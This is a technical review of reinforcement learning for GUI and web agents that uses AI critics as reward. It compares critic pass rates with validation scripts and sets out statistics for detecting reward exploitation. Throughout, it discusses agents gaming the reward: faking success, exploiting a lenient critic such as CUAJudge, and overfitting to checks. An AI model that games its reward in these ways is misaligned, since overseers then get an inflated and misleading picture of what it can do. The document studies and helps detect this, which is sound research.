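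The share of rewarded programs that were false positives also stayed flat from the first steps, even when training continued to 800 steps. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. The share stayed flat in a second small model and fell in a third. Zhang concludes that training rewarded mistakes the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. In the formula, α was above zero but did not rise, so the reward was too high throughout, but the gap between it and true success did not widen.

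About 48 percent of the false positives in the main experiment were programs with real bugs. Many of the others came from disagreements between the two sets of tests, so the 8.37 points overstate how much the weak tests rewarded incorrect programs.

### What could reconcile the results

The most plausible explanation is that some exploits work on every problem while others work on only one. A word that gets the checker to accept wrong answers on every problem earns reward in every group, so each success makes the policy more likely to use it on all problems. A wrong program that passes one problem's tests is useless on the next, so training can reinforce it only when that problem comes up again. It is also unlikely to hurt performance on held-out problems.

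The size of the reward also differs. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the bonus was added to the normal score, so an answer with the favoured feature always received more than the same answer without it. A wrong program that passes a weak test receives no more than a correct one. Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts that when several kinds of answer get the same full reward, the one that was most common at the start will come to dominate. That would be a correct program on problems the model can usually solve, and the wrong program that passes on problems it cannot.

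A GUI critic can give an agent more to gain from faking success than the leaky tests did, because a failure that the critic always accepts gets more reward on average than real successes that it sometimes rejects. Raising recall therefore reduces the incentive to switch from doing the task to appearing to do it, a benefit that the formula for precision leaves out. *Checking the Checkers* reports a related result from the arithmetic experiments, where a planted trigger that worked only half the time did not become dominant.

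Model size could also explain part of the difference. Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model might find more general weaknesses. Exploitation can also begin too late to appear in a short training run. Two of Wang and colleagues' six cases began after step 400, but this explanation is weaker because Zhang extended training to 800 steps.

These explanations suggest that a GUI critic's mistakes can carry different risks even if they add equally to α on a benchmark of recorded runs. Misreading one app's unusual icon may affect only a few tasks, but if the critic relies on a claim of success or ignores unsaved changes, the policy can earn reward with the same behaviour across many apps.

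The evidence for these distinctions comes from text, arithmetic and programming, and from a narrow set of models. *Checking the Checkers* notes that 44 of the 46 training studies it covers used a Qwen model. GUI agents also take many actions per run, so a policy has more ways to produce a misleading result and gets less precise feedback about which action led to the reward.

### The earlier work on reward models

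Researchers measured the same problem in chatbot training before they trained GUI agents this way. Human ratings are expensive, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimize the chatbot for that model's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies how long this optimization keeps improving the answers.

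In the experiments, a large "gold" reward model replaced human judgment. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. The policy then trained on a proxy's score, and the gold model measured the result. The gold model had the same role as held-out scripts for a GUI agent, except that its score was correct by definition.

To measure how far training had changed the policy, they used *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between its outputs and those of the original model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

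*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each setting. The score rises at first, peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), and then falls. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, for example, it peaks at a gain of 1.8 when *d* is about 4.5 and returns to its starting level at about 12.2. The proxy's score kept rising past the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so the peak came later and was higher. Using a larger policy hardly changed where it came.

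Gao and colleagues also show why noise alone doesn't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy score still raises the expected gold score, but by less. When the gold score and the noise have equal variance, each point gained on the proxy raises the expected gold score by half a point. The result for fixed ρ and α is similar. The gold score can fall only if the relation between the two scores changes as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true when the policy writes extremely long ones.

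*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended this result to methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. It found that the same curve fits these methods, so removing the reward model does not prevent overoptimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of training data, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clear formula. In their analysis, the largest possible gain grows roughly with

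√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence that the policy is allowed. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimization has no information left to use and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. In their experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, this formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results.

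Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the achievable gain slowly. Increasing *M* from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 11 percent, if the data remain the limiting factor.

Neither formula gives a safe amount of training on a critic like OS-Themis, which prompts a general model and has no comparison dataset of its own from which to take *M*. OS-Themis also gives yes-or-no rewards, and Egashira and colleagues' results with such rewards range from a short delay to complete collapse, depending on the error. A developer has to find the turning point by scoring runs with an evaluator that isn't part of the reward, as Wan and colleagues did when they ran OSWorld's scripts on their training runs.

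## What training runs scored both ways have shown

Wan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how the two scores move, because both the reward critic and OSWorld's scripts scored every training run. With one critic, the critic's score (C) rose by 30 points while the scripts' score (V) rose by five. With two other critics, the scores stayed much closer together. Most other GUI studies publish only final scores, and studies on live websites usually use a second model instead of scripts to check results.

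### The SeekJudge experiment

Wan and colleagues trained two policies, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, separately on three OSWorld domains. Chrome had 23 training tasks and 23 test tasks, Impress had 24 and 23, and the operating system had 12 and 12. For each policy and domain, they trained four copies that differed only in the source of the reward: OSWorld's scripts, SeekJudge, CUAJudge or OS-Themis. SeekJudge gave its graded reward, and the other three gave yes-or-no verdicts.

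Each policy trained for 75 steps and made eight attempts at each of eight tasks per step, for a total of 4,800 runs. Because there were so few tasks, the policies attempted each Chrome or Impress task about 200 times and each operating system task about 400 times.

The published changes in C and V are for Qwen3-VL-8B only and are averaged over the three domains. The *unconfirmed gain* is the rise in C minus the rise in V.

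| Source of the reward | Rise in C | Rise in V | Unconfirmed gain | C − V at the start | C − V at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | +16.0 | +16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 | +4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | +30.1 | +5.1 | +25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 | +2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

The pass rate rose only a sixth as much under the scripts as under CUAJudge. If both evaluators' error rates had stayed fixed, this would mean the scripts detected at most a sixth of the real improvement. On Lù and Kazemnejad's web runs, scripts would have detected about half. CUAJudge therefore probably became more lenient as the policy changed, although the pass rates alone don't show which evaluator was wrong on any given run.

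CUAJudge was stricter than the scripts at first and more lenient by the end. C and V were equal at some point in between, and a developer who compared them only then would have concluded that the critic was well calibrated, even though the two scores were moving apart.

OS-Themis accepted fewer runs than the scripts throughout. V averaged about 43 percent, so a gap of 14 to 17 points means OS-Themis accepted roughly two-thirds as many runs as the scripts did. A strict critic like this can still have an unconfirmed gain. C rose faster than V, which narrowed the gap and made the two evaluators appear to agree more.

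OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed gain, partly because its policy changed little. For each point that C rose, V rose by 0.63 points under OS-Themis and 0.69 under SeekJudge, but by 0.17 under CUAJudge. SeekJudge's 4.2 points and OS-Themis's 2.9 are too close to rank the two, because training success had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across repeated training runs.

Each published rate is a moving average in which the newest step has a weight of only 5 percent. This removes noise, but the average can trail the policy by almost 20 steps, so the final values partly describe an earlier policy and probably understate the changes. SeekJudge's C also depends on the threshold that divides its graded score into pass and fail, so C doesn't record reward gains that don't cross that threshold.

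### Success on new tasks

Wan and colleagues used OSWorld's scripts to measure success on both the training and the test tasks. The table shows averages across the three domains. Two of the training averages, for UI-TARS with the scripts' reward and with CUAJudge's, were calculated from the published domain results.

| Source of the reward | UI-TARS, training tasks | UI-TARS, test tasks | Qwen3-VL, training tasks | Qwen3-VL, test tasks |
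|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | 46.6% | 22.9% | 56.2% | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 38.9% | 28.0% | 48.9% | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 37.7% | 24.5% | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 17.6% | 22.5% | 42.8% | 25.6% |

Training and test scores are not directly comparable because the policy ran under different settings. In training it chose its actions with some randomness and had at most 15 actions per run, while in testing it always took its most probable action and had up to 25.

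Qwen3-VL did almost equally well on the test tasks when trained with CUAJudge and with OS-Themis, although the unconfirmed gain was 25.0 points with CUAJudge and 2.9 with OS-Themis. A small unconfirmed gain is therefore not enough to show that a reward is good, because the critic may agree with the scripts about the direction of change and still improve the policy very little.

Averaged over all six settings, the policies trained with CUAJudge and OS-Themis did worse on the test tasks at step 75 than at step 15. Yet V on the training tasks rose for Qwen3-VL under both critics, so scripts that score only those tasks can miss this kind of decline.

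Training on SeekJudge's reward led to higher scores on the test tasks than training on the scripts' reward, by 3.3 points on average. This is surprising because the scripts also decided what counted as success in the test, so we would expect a policy trained on their verdicts to do best. On the training tasks, the policy trained on the scripts' reward did do best, by about 7.5 points.

SeekJudge's lead over the scripts on the test tasks averages 5.1 points for UI-TARS and 1.5 for Qwen3-VL, but on Qwen3-VL's operating-system tasks it did 2.5 points worse. Wan and colleagues give the overall average lead a standard error of 1.15 points, based on the variation between repeated trainings. They had only three pairs of repeats, so the standard error is uncertain. Allowing for that, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.4 to +7.0 points. SeekJudge's reward was probably better in these settings,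 but the experiment doesn't rule out a tie.

### Why a critic's reward might beat the scripts'

The policies trained on the scripts' rewards may have done worse on the test tasks because they overfitted. After 200 or 400 attempts at the same task, a policy can learn a sequence of actions that passes that task's check but is useless on other tasks. SeekJudge's graded reward may also have helped because it carries more information than a yes-or-no verdict, especially when every attempt in a group fails. A third possibility is that SeekJudge's verdicts were more accurate than the scripts'.

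Wan and colleagues tested the effect of grading by training UI-TARS on Impress with three versions of SeekJudge's reward:

| Reward | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts, yes or no | 43.0% | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, yes or no | 21.1% | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, graded score | 24.3% | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, graded score plus step scores | 30.1% | 38.8% |

With a plain yes-or-no verdict, SeekJudge beat the scripts by 5.5 points in this setting, about two-thirds of the full version's 8.4-point lead, so most of its advantage does not come from grading. The graded score alone did slightly worse than the yes-or-no verdict, and adding the step scores raised the result by 5.2 points. These differences are small compared with the variation between repeated training runs, so the contribution of the step scores is uncertain.

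Another experiment makes that contribution look less dependable. By default, the step scores only adjust the reward for the whole run. Wan and colleagues also tried adding each step's score to that step's reward, so that good and bad actions in the same run received different rewards. Compared with the default, this lowered UI-TARS's test success on operating-system tasks by 10.0 points but raised Qwen3-VL's by 10.3. Average success fell by 3.4 points for UI-TARS and hardly changed for Qwen3-VL.

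Overfitting is consistent with the reversal between training and test tasks but can't fully explain it. On Impress, UI-TARS scored higher on the test tasks when trained on any of the three critics' rewards than on the scripts' reward, reaching 33.5 percent with CUAJudge and about 32.5 percent with OS-Themis. We would expect this if training on the scripts had harmed the policy. For Qwen3-VL on Impress, however, the published averages imply about 49 percent with the scripts' reward and about 41 percent with two of the three critics, CUAJudge and OS-Themis.

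More accurate verdicts could explain why SeekJudge did better than the other critics, but less clearly why it beat the scripts. If the scripts wrongly reject some good runs, they also do so in the test, which should favour a policy trained to satisfy them. Those errors would hurt that policy only if they differed from task to task, so that learning to pass a faulty check in training did not help it pass the checks in the test.

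The scripts' influence on SeekJudge's scoring formula also cannot account for most of SeekJudge's lead, which for UI-TARS on Impress survived with a formula fitted to other runs. Repeating the comparison with hundreds of training tasks would be a better test of overfitting, because the scripts' disadvantage should shrink if it came from too much practice on too few tasks.

### Web agents checked by another model

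For agents on live websites, the outside check is usually a model too. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter web agent and tried three judges as the source of its reward. The default was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which cost about $545 for the 43,200 verdicts that training typically needed. To reduce this cost, they trained an eight-billion-parameter judge to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts and explanations on 12,500 runs. The third judge was Qwen3-VL-8B without any special training.

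With the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B as judge, the training reward rose higher than with the other two judges, but success on the Online-Mind2Web benchmark was substantially lower. Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking. The reward and the evaluation came from different tasks, so comparing them isolates the judge's errors less cleanly than comparing C and V on the same runs would. But the other two judges did not produce this pattern, so the weak judge is the most likely cause.

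Qwen3-VL-8B can supply a useful reward despite this result. It powered the smaller version of OS-Themis, which improved Li and colleagues' phone agents on AndroidWorld. OS-Themis checks selected steps separately, while Yang and colleagues' judge receives the action history and three recent screenshots in one request. The phone agents also trained on far fewer runs, so they had less opportunity to exploit the critic's weaknesses.

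The imitation judge did almost as well as GPT-4.1. The policy passed 52.0 percent of tasks on average before reinforcement learning, 68.4 percent after training with GPT-4.1, and 68.3 percent after training with the imitation judge. The individual benchmarks are less uniform:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Evaluator | Reward from GPT-4.1 | Reward from the imitation judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 595 | GPT-4o | 74.1% | 68.9% |
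| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | o4-mini | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| DeepShop | 150 | GPT-4o | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| Average of the three | | | 68.4% | 68.3% |

The near-tie depends on giving each benchmark equal weight. Across all 1,045 tasks, GPT-4.1's policy passed about 70.6 percent and the imitation judge's policy about 68.4 percent. The imitation judge still came close and cost much less.

All the evaluators in the table are OpenAI models, like the judge that supplied the reward or taught the model that did. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to plot progress during training, so those curves can show when a policy exploits Qwen3-VL-8B's mistakes, but not when it exploits GPT-4.1's. The test of the imitation judge's accuracy similarly favors that judge, because it measures agreement with GPT-4.1, which was 89.8 percent on 500 new runs. On AgentRewardBench, which has human labels, the imitation judge's precision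 and recall were both about 73 percent. Yang and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because those runs lack some of the information the judge normally receives.

They also reviewed 100 failed runs and traced 9 percent of the failures to problems with the task or the judge. Reviewing failed runs can find good work that the judge rejected, but finding failures that the judge accepted would require reviewing the runs that passed.

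Reward and evaluation success can also diverge when the judge isn't the cause. Yang and colleagues varied how many times the policy learned from each batch of runs. With two passes, reward and evaluation success both improved. With three, reward stayed high, but evaluation success peaked early and then declined. If the default judge supplied the reward here, GPT-4.1 scored both training and evaluation, so a difference between judges can't explain the decline. The policy probably overfit to the reused runs and became less effective on new tasks.

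*Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), another web project, had the same limited independence. It trained agents on recorded and synthetic websites with GPT-4o as the reward judge, which agreed with human evaluations 88 percent of the time. Its eight-billion-parameter agent improved from 24.8 to 35.6 percent on average across three live-web benchmarks, including DeepShop and Online-Mind2Web.

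Kar and colleagues scored two of the benchmarks with their official judges and the third with WebVoyager's judge. If DeepShop's judge ran on GPT-4o, as it did for Yang and colleagues, then GPT-4o both rewarded the agent and measured its success on DeepShop. The agent improved by between 10 and 12 points on all three benchmarks, so it shows no special advantage on DeepShop. But judges built on similar models could share a mistake that comparing them would not reveal.

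### Studies that publish only the final scores

Some phone and desktop studies have a more independent evaluator but publish only its verdict on the finished policy. Xiong and colleagues compared four critics this way on MobileWorld, a phone benchmark. Their own critic, AdaptRubric, sorts each instruction into one of eight categories and retrieves a checklist for that category. It then adds up to two requirements specific to the task, such as where in a note the new text belongs. They trained the same eight-billion-parameter phone agent with each critic for two passes over the tasks:

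| Source of the reward | Success on MobileWorld | Tasks out of 117 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.70% | 23 |
| ZeroGUI | 22.22% | 26 |
| OS-Themis | 22.22% | 26 |
| DigiRL | 23.08% | 27 |
| AdaptRubric | 23.93% | 28 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. The best and worst critics differ by two tasks, which is too little to rank the critics, because the margin of error Xiong and colleagues give for AdaptRubric is about one task. DigiRL scored one task higher than OS-Themis even though it accepted a third of the failed runs in Li and colleagues' offline test.

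All four critics seem to have helped, but the improvement over the original model is also uncertain because Xiong and colleagues took that model's score from another paper. AdaptRubric had an additional advantage because they built and refined its checklists using 232 recorded runs, half of them from MobileWorld and labelled by that benchmark's own evaluators. The test therefore had some influence on AdaptRubric's reward.

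In the ZeroGUI project, Yang, Su and colleagues examined how a critic's errors affect the finished policy. They labelled a sample of runs by hand and measured several versions of their critic against those labels. They then trained a policy with each version and tested the policies with OSWorld's scripts on tasks in Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC. The counts in the middle columns assume that the sample had 47 successful runs, which fits the percentages.

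| Version of the critic | Precision | Recall | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 29 | 25 | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's text | 44.3% | 74.5% | 35 | 44 | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, several verdicts combined | 61.5% | 51.1% | 24 | 15 | 27.2% |

When given the agent's text, the critic recognized six more successes but accepted 19 more failures, and the trained policy did slightly worse. Combining several verdicts made the critic stricter. It then missed almost half of the successes but produced the best policy. Yang, Su and colleagues conclude that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. The result suggests this, but the policies differ by only about three points. It also doesn't show whether precision or the margin matters more, because the margin depends on how many failures the sample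 contained, which can't be determined from the percentages.

The scripts also revealed a side effect of training in ZeroGUI's main experiment. UI-TARS's success rate rose from 17.7 to 20.2 percent on all 369 OSWorld tasks and from 11.3 to 15.8 percent on the 339 feasible ones. These figures imply that its success rate on the 30 impossible tasks fell from about 90 to about 70 percent, because the trained agent declared them infeasible less often. Yang, Su and colleagues suggest that false acceptances may have made it overconfident. The average over all tasks hides this loss and understates the gain on feasible tasks.

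Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used a much simpler critic. A 7-billion-parameter model judged each run from only the instruction and the final screenshot. Training on its judgments, with a separate policy for each operating system, raised success rates from 8.4 to 14.9 percent on macOSWorld, from 33.1 to 35.7 percent on Windows Agent Arena, and from 28.3 to 41.8 percent on OSWorld.

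They then tried to correct the reward for the critic's errors. They estimated its recall ρ and false-positive rate α on a third of their own tasks, which they kept out of training, and replaced each verdict *r* (1 or 0) with

(*r* − α) / (ρ − α)

If the estimates are right, the average corrected reward is 1 for successful runs and 0 for failed ones. Success rates rose further, to 20.3, 44.2 and 43.2 percent on the three benchmarks. The reason is unclear, because the formula shifts and rescales the rewards without changing which runs the critic accepts. GRPO's normalization within each group would cancel the shift and rescaling. Sumyk and Kosovan used PPO instead, where the correction can change the size of the updates and gives rejected runs a negative reward.

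The correction also assumes that ρ and α stay the same during training. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that both values may shift as the agent reaches new kinds of screens. Scoring the training runs with both the critic and an independent evaluator could have shown whether this happened, but they report only the final success rates.

Of these GUI studies, only the one by Wan and colleagues plots the critic's and the scripts' pass rates on the same runs throughout training. Few even compare a critic's reward with a benchmark's own scripts at the end of training. Wan and colleagues believe theirs is the first to train with a critic in place of those scripts and compare the results. In their review of earlier work, *OpenWebRL*, *OS-Themis* and VAGEN compared their critics only with other critics or with the untrained policy. StainFlow and ADMIRE added a learned reward to AndroidWorld's scripts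 instead of replacing them. PRO-CUA outperformed a rule-based reward, but that rule checked whether the agent's actions matched a reference solution, and a GPT-5 judge measured success.

The only paired curves among these studies therefore come from one eight-billion-parameter policy model, which trained on 59 desktop tasks in total, for 75 steps in each domain.

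## Deciding what a gap between the two scores means

The critic's score (C) can rise faster than the rule-based validation score (V) because the policy has learned to exploit the critic, because the validation scripts reject good runs, because the two scores come from different tasks, or by chance. Several of these causes can operate at once, so a developer has to estimate how much of the gap comes from each.

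| Explanation | What has happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | The critic accepts more failures than it did before | Human reviewers find more failures among the critic's accepted runs late in training than early on |
| Script errors | The policy improved, but the scripts reject some of its successes | Reviewers side with the critic on the disputed runs |
| Different tasks | The policy improved mainly on the tasks it practised | The gap disappears when both evaluators score the same runs |
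| Chance | Neither score has moved as much as it seems | The gap shrinks when the developer repeats the evaluation or the training |

### Scoring the same runs

Differences between tasks are the easiest explanation to check, and they can produce a large gap. When Wan and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the scripts' reward for Chrome tasks, it passed 54.9 percent of runs on the training tasks and 14.5 percent on the test tasks. The same kind of script scored both sets, so the 40-point difference didn't come from disagreement between evaluators. A developer who compared C on training tasks with V on test tasks could mistake a difference like this for exploitation.

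The remedy is to score the validation runs with the critic too. Suppose C rises by 20 points on the training tasks while V rises by 5 on the validation tasks. If C also rises by about 5 on the validation tasks, the policy's gains have not carried over to new tasks. If C rises by 20 there, the two evaluators score the same behaviour differently. Wan and colleagues computed both scores on the same training runs, so a difference in tasks can't explain the 25-point unconfirmed gain under CUAJudge.

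### How much script errors can explain

If the scripts have a margin of *m* and their error rates stay fixed, V rises by *m* times the true gain. C can rise by at most the full true gain if the critic's error rates are fixed too. Therefore

rise in C / rise in V ≤ 1 / *m*

The scripts' margin on Lù and Kazemnejad's AgentRewardBench was about 0.52, so C could rise at most 1.9 times as fast as V there.

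In Wan and colleagues' training runs, C rose 1.4 times as fast as V under SeekJudge, 1.6 times as fast under OS-Themis and 5.9 times as fast under CUAJudge. Script errors of this size could account for the first two ratios but not for CUAJudge's. This is only an illustration, because the error rates come from web tasks and the curves from desktop tasks. The ceiling also varies widely among the five web benchmarks in the set:

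| Benchmark | Successes | Failures | Script recall | Script false-positive rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena (business software) | 37 | 27 | 92% | 0% | 1.1 |
| VisualWebArena (tasks that need images) | 79 | 197 | 58% | 4% | 1.8 |
| WebArena | 119 | 191 | 54% | 9% | 2.2 |
| WorkArena++ (longer business tasks) | 52 | 296 | 38% | 1% | 2.7 |
| AssistantBench (live websites) | 8 | 100 | 12% | 3% | 10.5 |

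The counts and the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages. AssistantBench has too few successes for a reliable estimate, but scripts that miss most successes could in principle produce a ratio as high as CUAJudge's.

OSWorld's scripts are unlikely to be that poor. A ratio of 5.9 requires a margin of 17 points or less. V averaged about 45 percent while the policy trained on CUAJudge's reward, and with a margin that small, the scripts could accept 45 percent of runs only if they also accepted at least 28 percent of failures. On the web runs, they accepted about 4 percent of failures.

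A ratio below the ceiling doesn't prove that the critic is sound, because the ceiling assumes a perfect critic. An imperfect critic's expected ratio is its own margin divided by *m*. AgentRewardBench's error rates give expected ratios of about 1.3 for SeekJudge, 0.9 for CUAJudge and 0.7 for OS-Themis. OS-Themis's observed ratio of 1.6 is more than twice its expected value, so some of its rise in C could come from new false acceptances even though the ratio is below the ceiling. That ratio is calculated from small rises, though, so noise could have changed it considerably.

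### When the scripts' error rates change

The calculation can also make a gap look like exploitation when there is none. One reason is that script errors are often concentrated in particular tasks. Suppose the policy can already do half the tasks, and the scripts score those perfectly but reject every run on the other half. If the policy then learns the second half, C rises and V stays the same.

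Plotting C − V for each task helps show the cause of the gap. If a few tasks account for most of it, someone can read their evaluator scripts and look for a valid result that the script's author overlooked. A gap spread over most of the tasks is more likely to come from behaviour that the critic rewards on all of them.

It also helps to know where the evaluators disagreed before training. In the study of leaky programming tests, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the stricter ones. This count predicted which tasks would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the flagged tasks, 46 percent of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2 percent on the rest. A developer of GUI agents could do the same by running the untrained policy a few times on each task. Disagreements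 that stay on the same tasks during training suggest a standing fault in one evaluator, while new ones on many other tasks suggest that the policy has found something to exploit.

The scripts' recall can also change with how an agent works. On WebArena, Lù and Kazemnejad's experts judged 33.3 percent of runs successful for an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL and 55.1 percent for one built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scripts scored the two agents almost the same, at 29.5 and 30.8 percent. If training had turned the first agent into the second, a perfect critic's score would have risen by about 22 points and V by about one, with no exploitation.

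Some of these rejections come from wording. One script accepts only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejects a full sentence containing it. A policy could drift toward full sentences if its critic rewards complete answers. Two different models probably differ more than two versions of one policy, so this case is extreme, but it shows that a ratio above the ceiling isn't enough to tell which evaluator's error rates changed. For CUAJudge, exploitation is still the more likely cause, because training the same starting policy on the same tasks with two other critics produced no such gap.

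### How much could be chance

With *n* independent tasks, one run per task and a pass rate *p*, the standard error of the pass rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). At a 50 percent pass rate, this is about 6 points for 64 tasks and 4 points for 128, the sizes of the two validation sets in Li and colleagues' experiments. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so for a score of 50 percent on 64 tasks it runs from about 38 to 62 percent.

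Some of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and some from luck within each run, which matters a great deal for GUI agents. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business applications, reports that small random differences at a decision point, such as which application to open first, can lead two attempts at the same task to take entirely different paths. The variation was largest on tasks that involve several applications.

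Repeating each task reduces the luck but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the effect for tasks whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two runs per task cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. The resulting standard errors, in percentage points, are:

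| Runs per task | 64 tasks | 128 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| No limit | 3.6 | 2.6 |

Four runs on each of 64 tasks give the same precision as one run on each of 128 tasks, but require twice as many runs. Repeating runs can still be less work, because new tasks need new scripts. The 256 runs are not independent, and treating them as if they were would give a standard error of 3.1 points instead of 4.4. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, resamples whole groups of related results.

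Making the policy always choose its most probable action does not solve the problem. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyzed 60,000 attempts at software-repair tasks and found standard deviations above 1.5 points even with no deliberate randomness in sampling. Miller adds that removing randomness can make scores less precise, because the model then always passes a task it would otherwise pass 60 percent of the time and always fails one it would otherwise pass 40 percent of the time.

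Comparing two versions of a policy on the same tasks measures the gain more precisely than using different tasks, because it removes the noise that comes from some tasks being easier than others. Suppose a policy passes 32 of 64 validation tasks before training and 40 afterwards, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. If the two evaluations used different tasks, the standard error of the gain would be 8.7 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −5 to +30. If they used the same tasks, and the trained policy passed ten that it had previously failed and failed two that it had previously passed, the standard error would be 5.2 points and the interval would run from about +2 to +23.

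The same method works for the gap. For each task *i*, let *c*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ be the critic's and the scripts' pass rates before training, and *c*′ᵢ and *v*′ᵢ the rates afterwards. The task's unconfirmed gain is

*u*ᵢ = (*c*′ᵢ − *v*′ᵢ) − (*c*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)

The overall unconfirmed gain is the average of the *u*ᵢ. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the *u*ᵢ divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks, even if the policy attempted each task hundreds of times.

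These calculations all leave out the randomness of training itself. Another training run from the same start would produce a different policy, and only repeated training measures how much the results vary. The variation between Wan and colleagues' repeated runs was far too small to explain an unconfirmed gain of 25 points, though it might explain OS-Themis's gain of 2.9 points.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

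When developers keep the saved version, or checkpoint, with the highest validation score, that score is biased upward. If five checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary independently, the highest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations above their true level. With one run on each of 64 tasks, under Miller's assumption about task difficulty, random variation between runs of the same task gives each checkpoint's score a standard deviation of 5.1 points. The highest score would then overstate the checkpoint's true level by about 6 points on average. With four runs per task, the bias falls to about 3 points.

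*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against making the same error when comparing agents, by reporting the best of several runs. The remedy is to run the chosen checkpoint again, preferably on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

Choosing a checkpoint by either score also distorts the gap. A checkpoint chosen for its high V probably scored high partly by chance, so C − V looks smaller than it really is. Choosing by C makes the gap look larger.

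Testing many pairs of checkpoints creates a similar problem. Li and colleagues validated their largest run at nine points, which allows 36 pairwise comparisons. If nothing had changed during training, an average of nearly two would still look significant at the 5 percent level. *evalci* corrects for the number of comparisons, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method to test several models at once. Deciding in advance to compare only the first and last checkpoints avoids the problem.

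### Using one validation set again and again

A validation set also loses value when developers keep adjusting their methods in response to it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. They then built a classifier from the 500 attributes most strongly correlated with the label in the training set, considering only those whose correlation also held up in the holdout set. Because the holdout set had been used to choose the attributes, the classifier's accuracy on it was above 63 percent, even though no classifier could truly do better than 50.

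An algorithm called Thresholdout limits how much the analyst learns from the holdout set. For each question, such as how accurate a classifier is, it compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the holdout data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, and the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting.

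*The Generic Holdout* (2018) objects that this condition is hard to meet. The number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout set's size, and an analyst who explores freely may soon reach that limit.

The formal guarantee is unattainable for GUI agents, because Dwork and colleagues' bound requires at least 480 independent tasks even for one question, with a tolerance of 10 points and 95 percent confidence. A developer with 64 tasks can still apply the underlying idea by checking only a coarse result, such as whether the gap exceeds 10 points, at times fixed in advance. Each time the developer changes a prompt, threshold or training setting because of the detailed scores, the next score becomes less trustworthy.

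### Auditing the disagreements by hand

Statistics can show that a gap is real, but someone has to look at the runs to decide which evaluator is wrong. The most informative runs are those the critic accepts and the scripts reject. Comparing such runs from early and late in training shows what changed.

Suppose that the critic accepts 60 runs that the scripts reject in a sample of 1,000 early runs, and 260 in a sample of 1,000 late runs. If disagreements in the other direction stay constant, the critic's score has risen 20 points more than the scripts' score. Reviewers check all 60 of the early runs in dispute and find that 20 failed. They then check a random 100 of the 260 late ones and find that 62 failed, which implies about 161 failures among the 260.

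| Disputed runs per 1,000 | Early | Late | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that the critic accepted | 20 | 161 | +141 |
| Successes that the scripts rejected | 40 | 99 | +59 |

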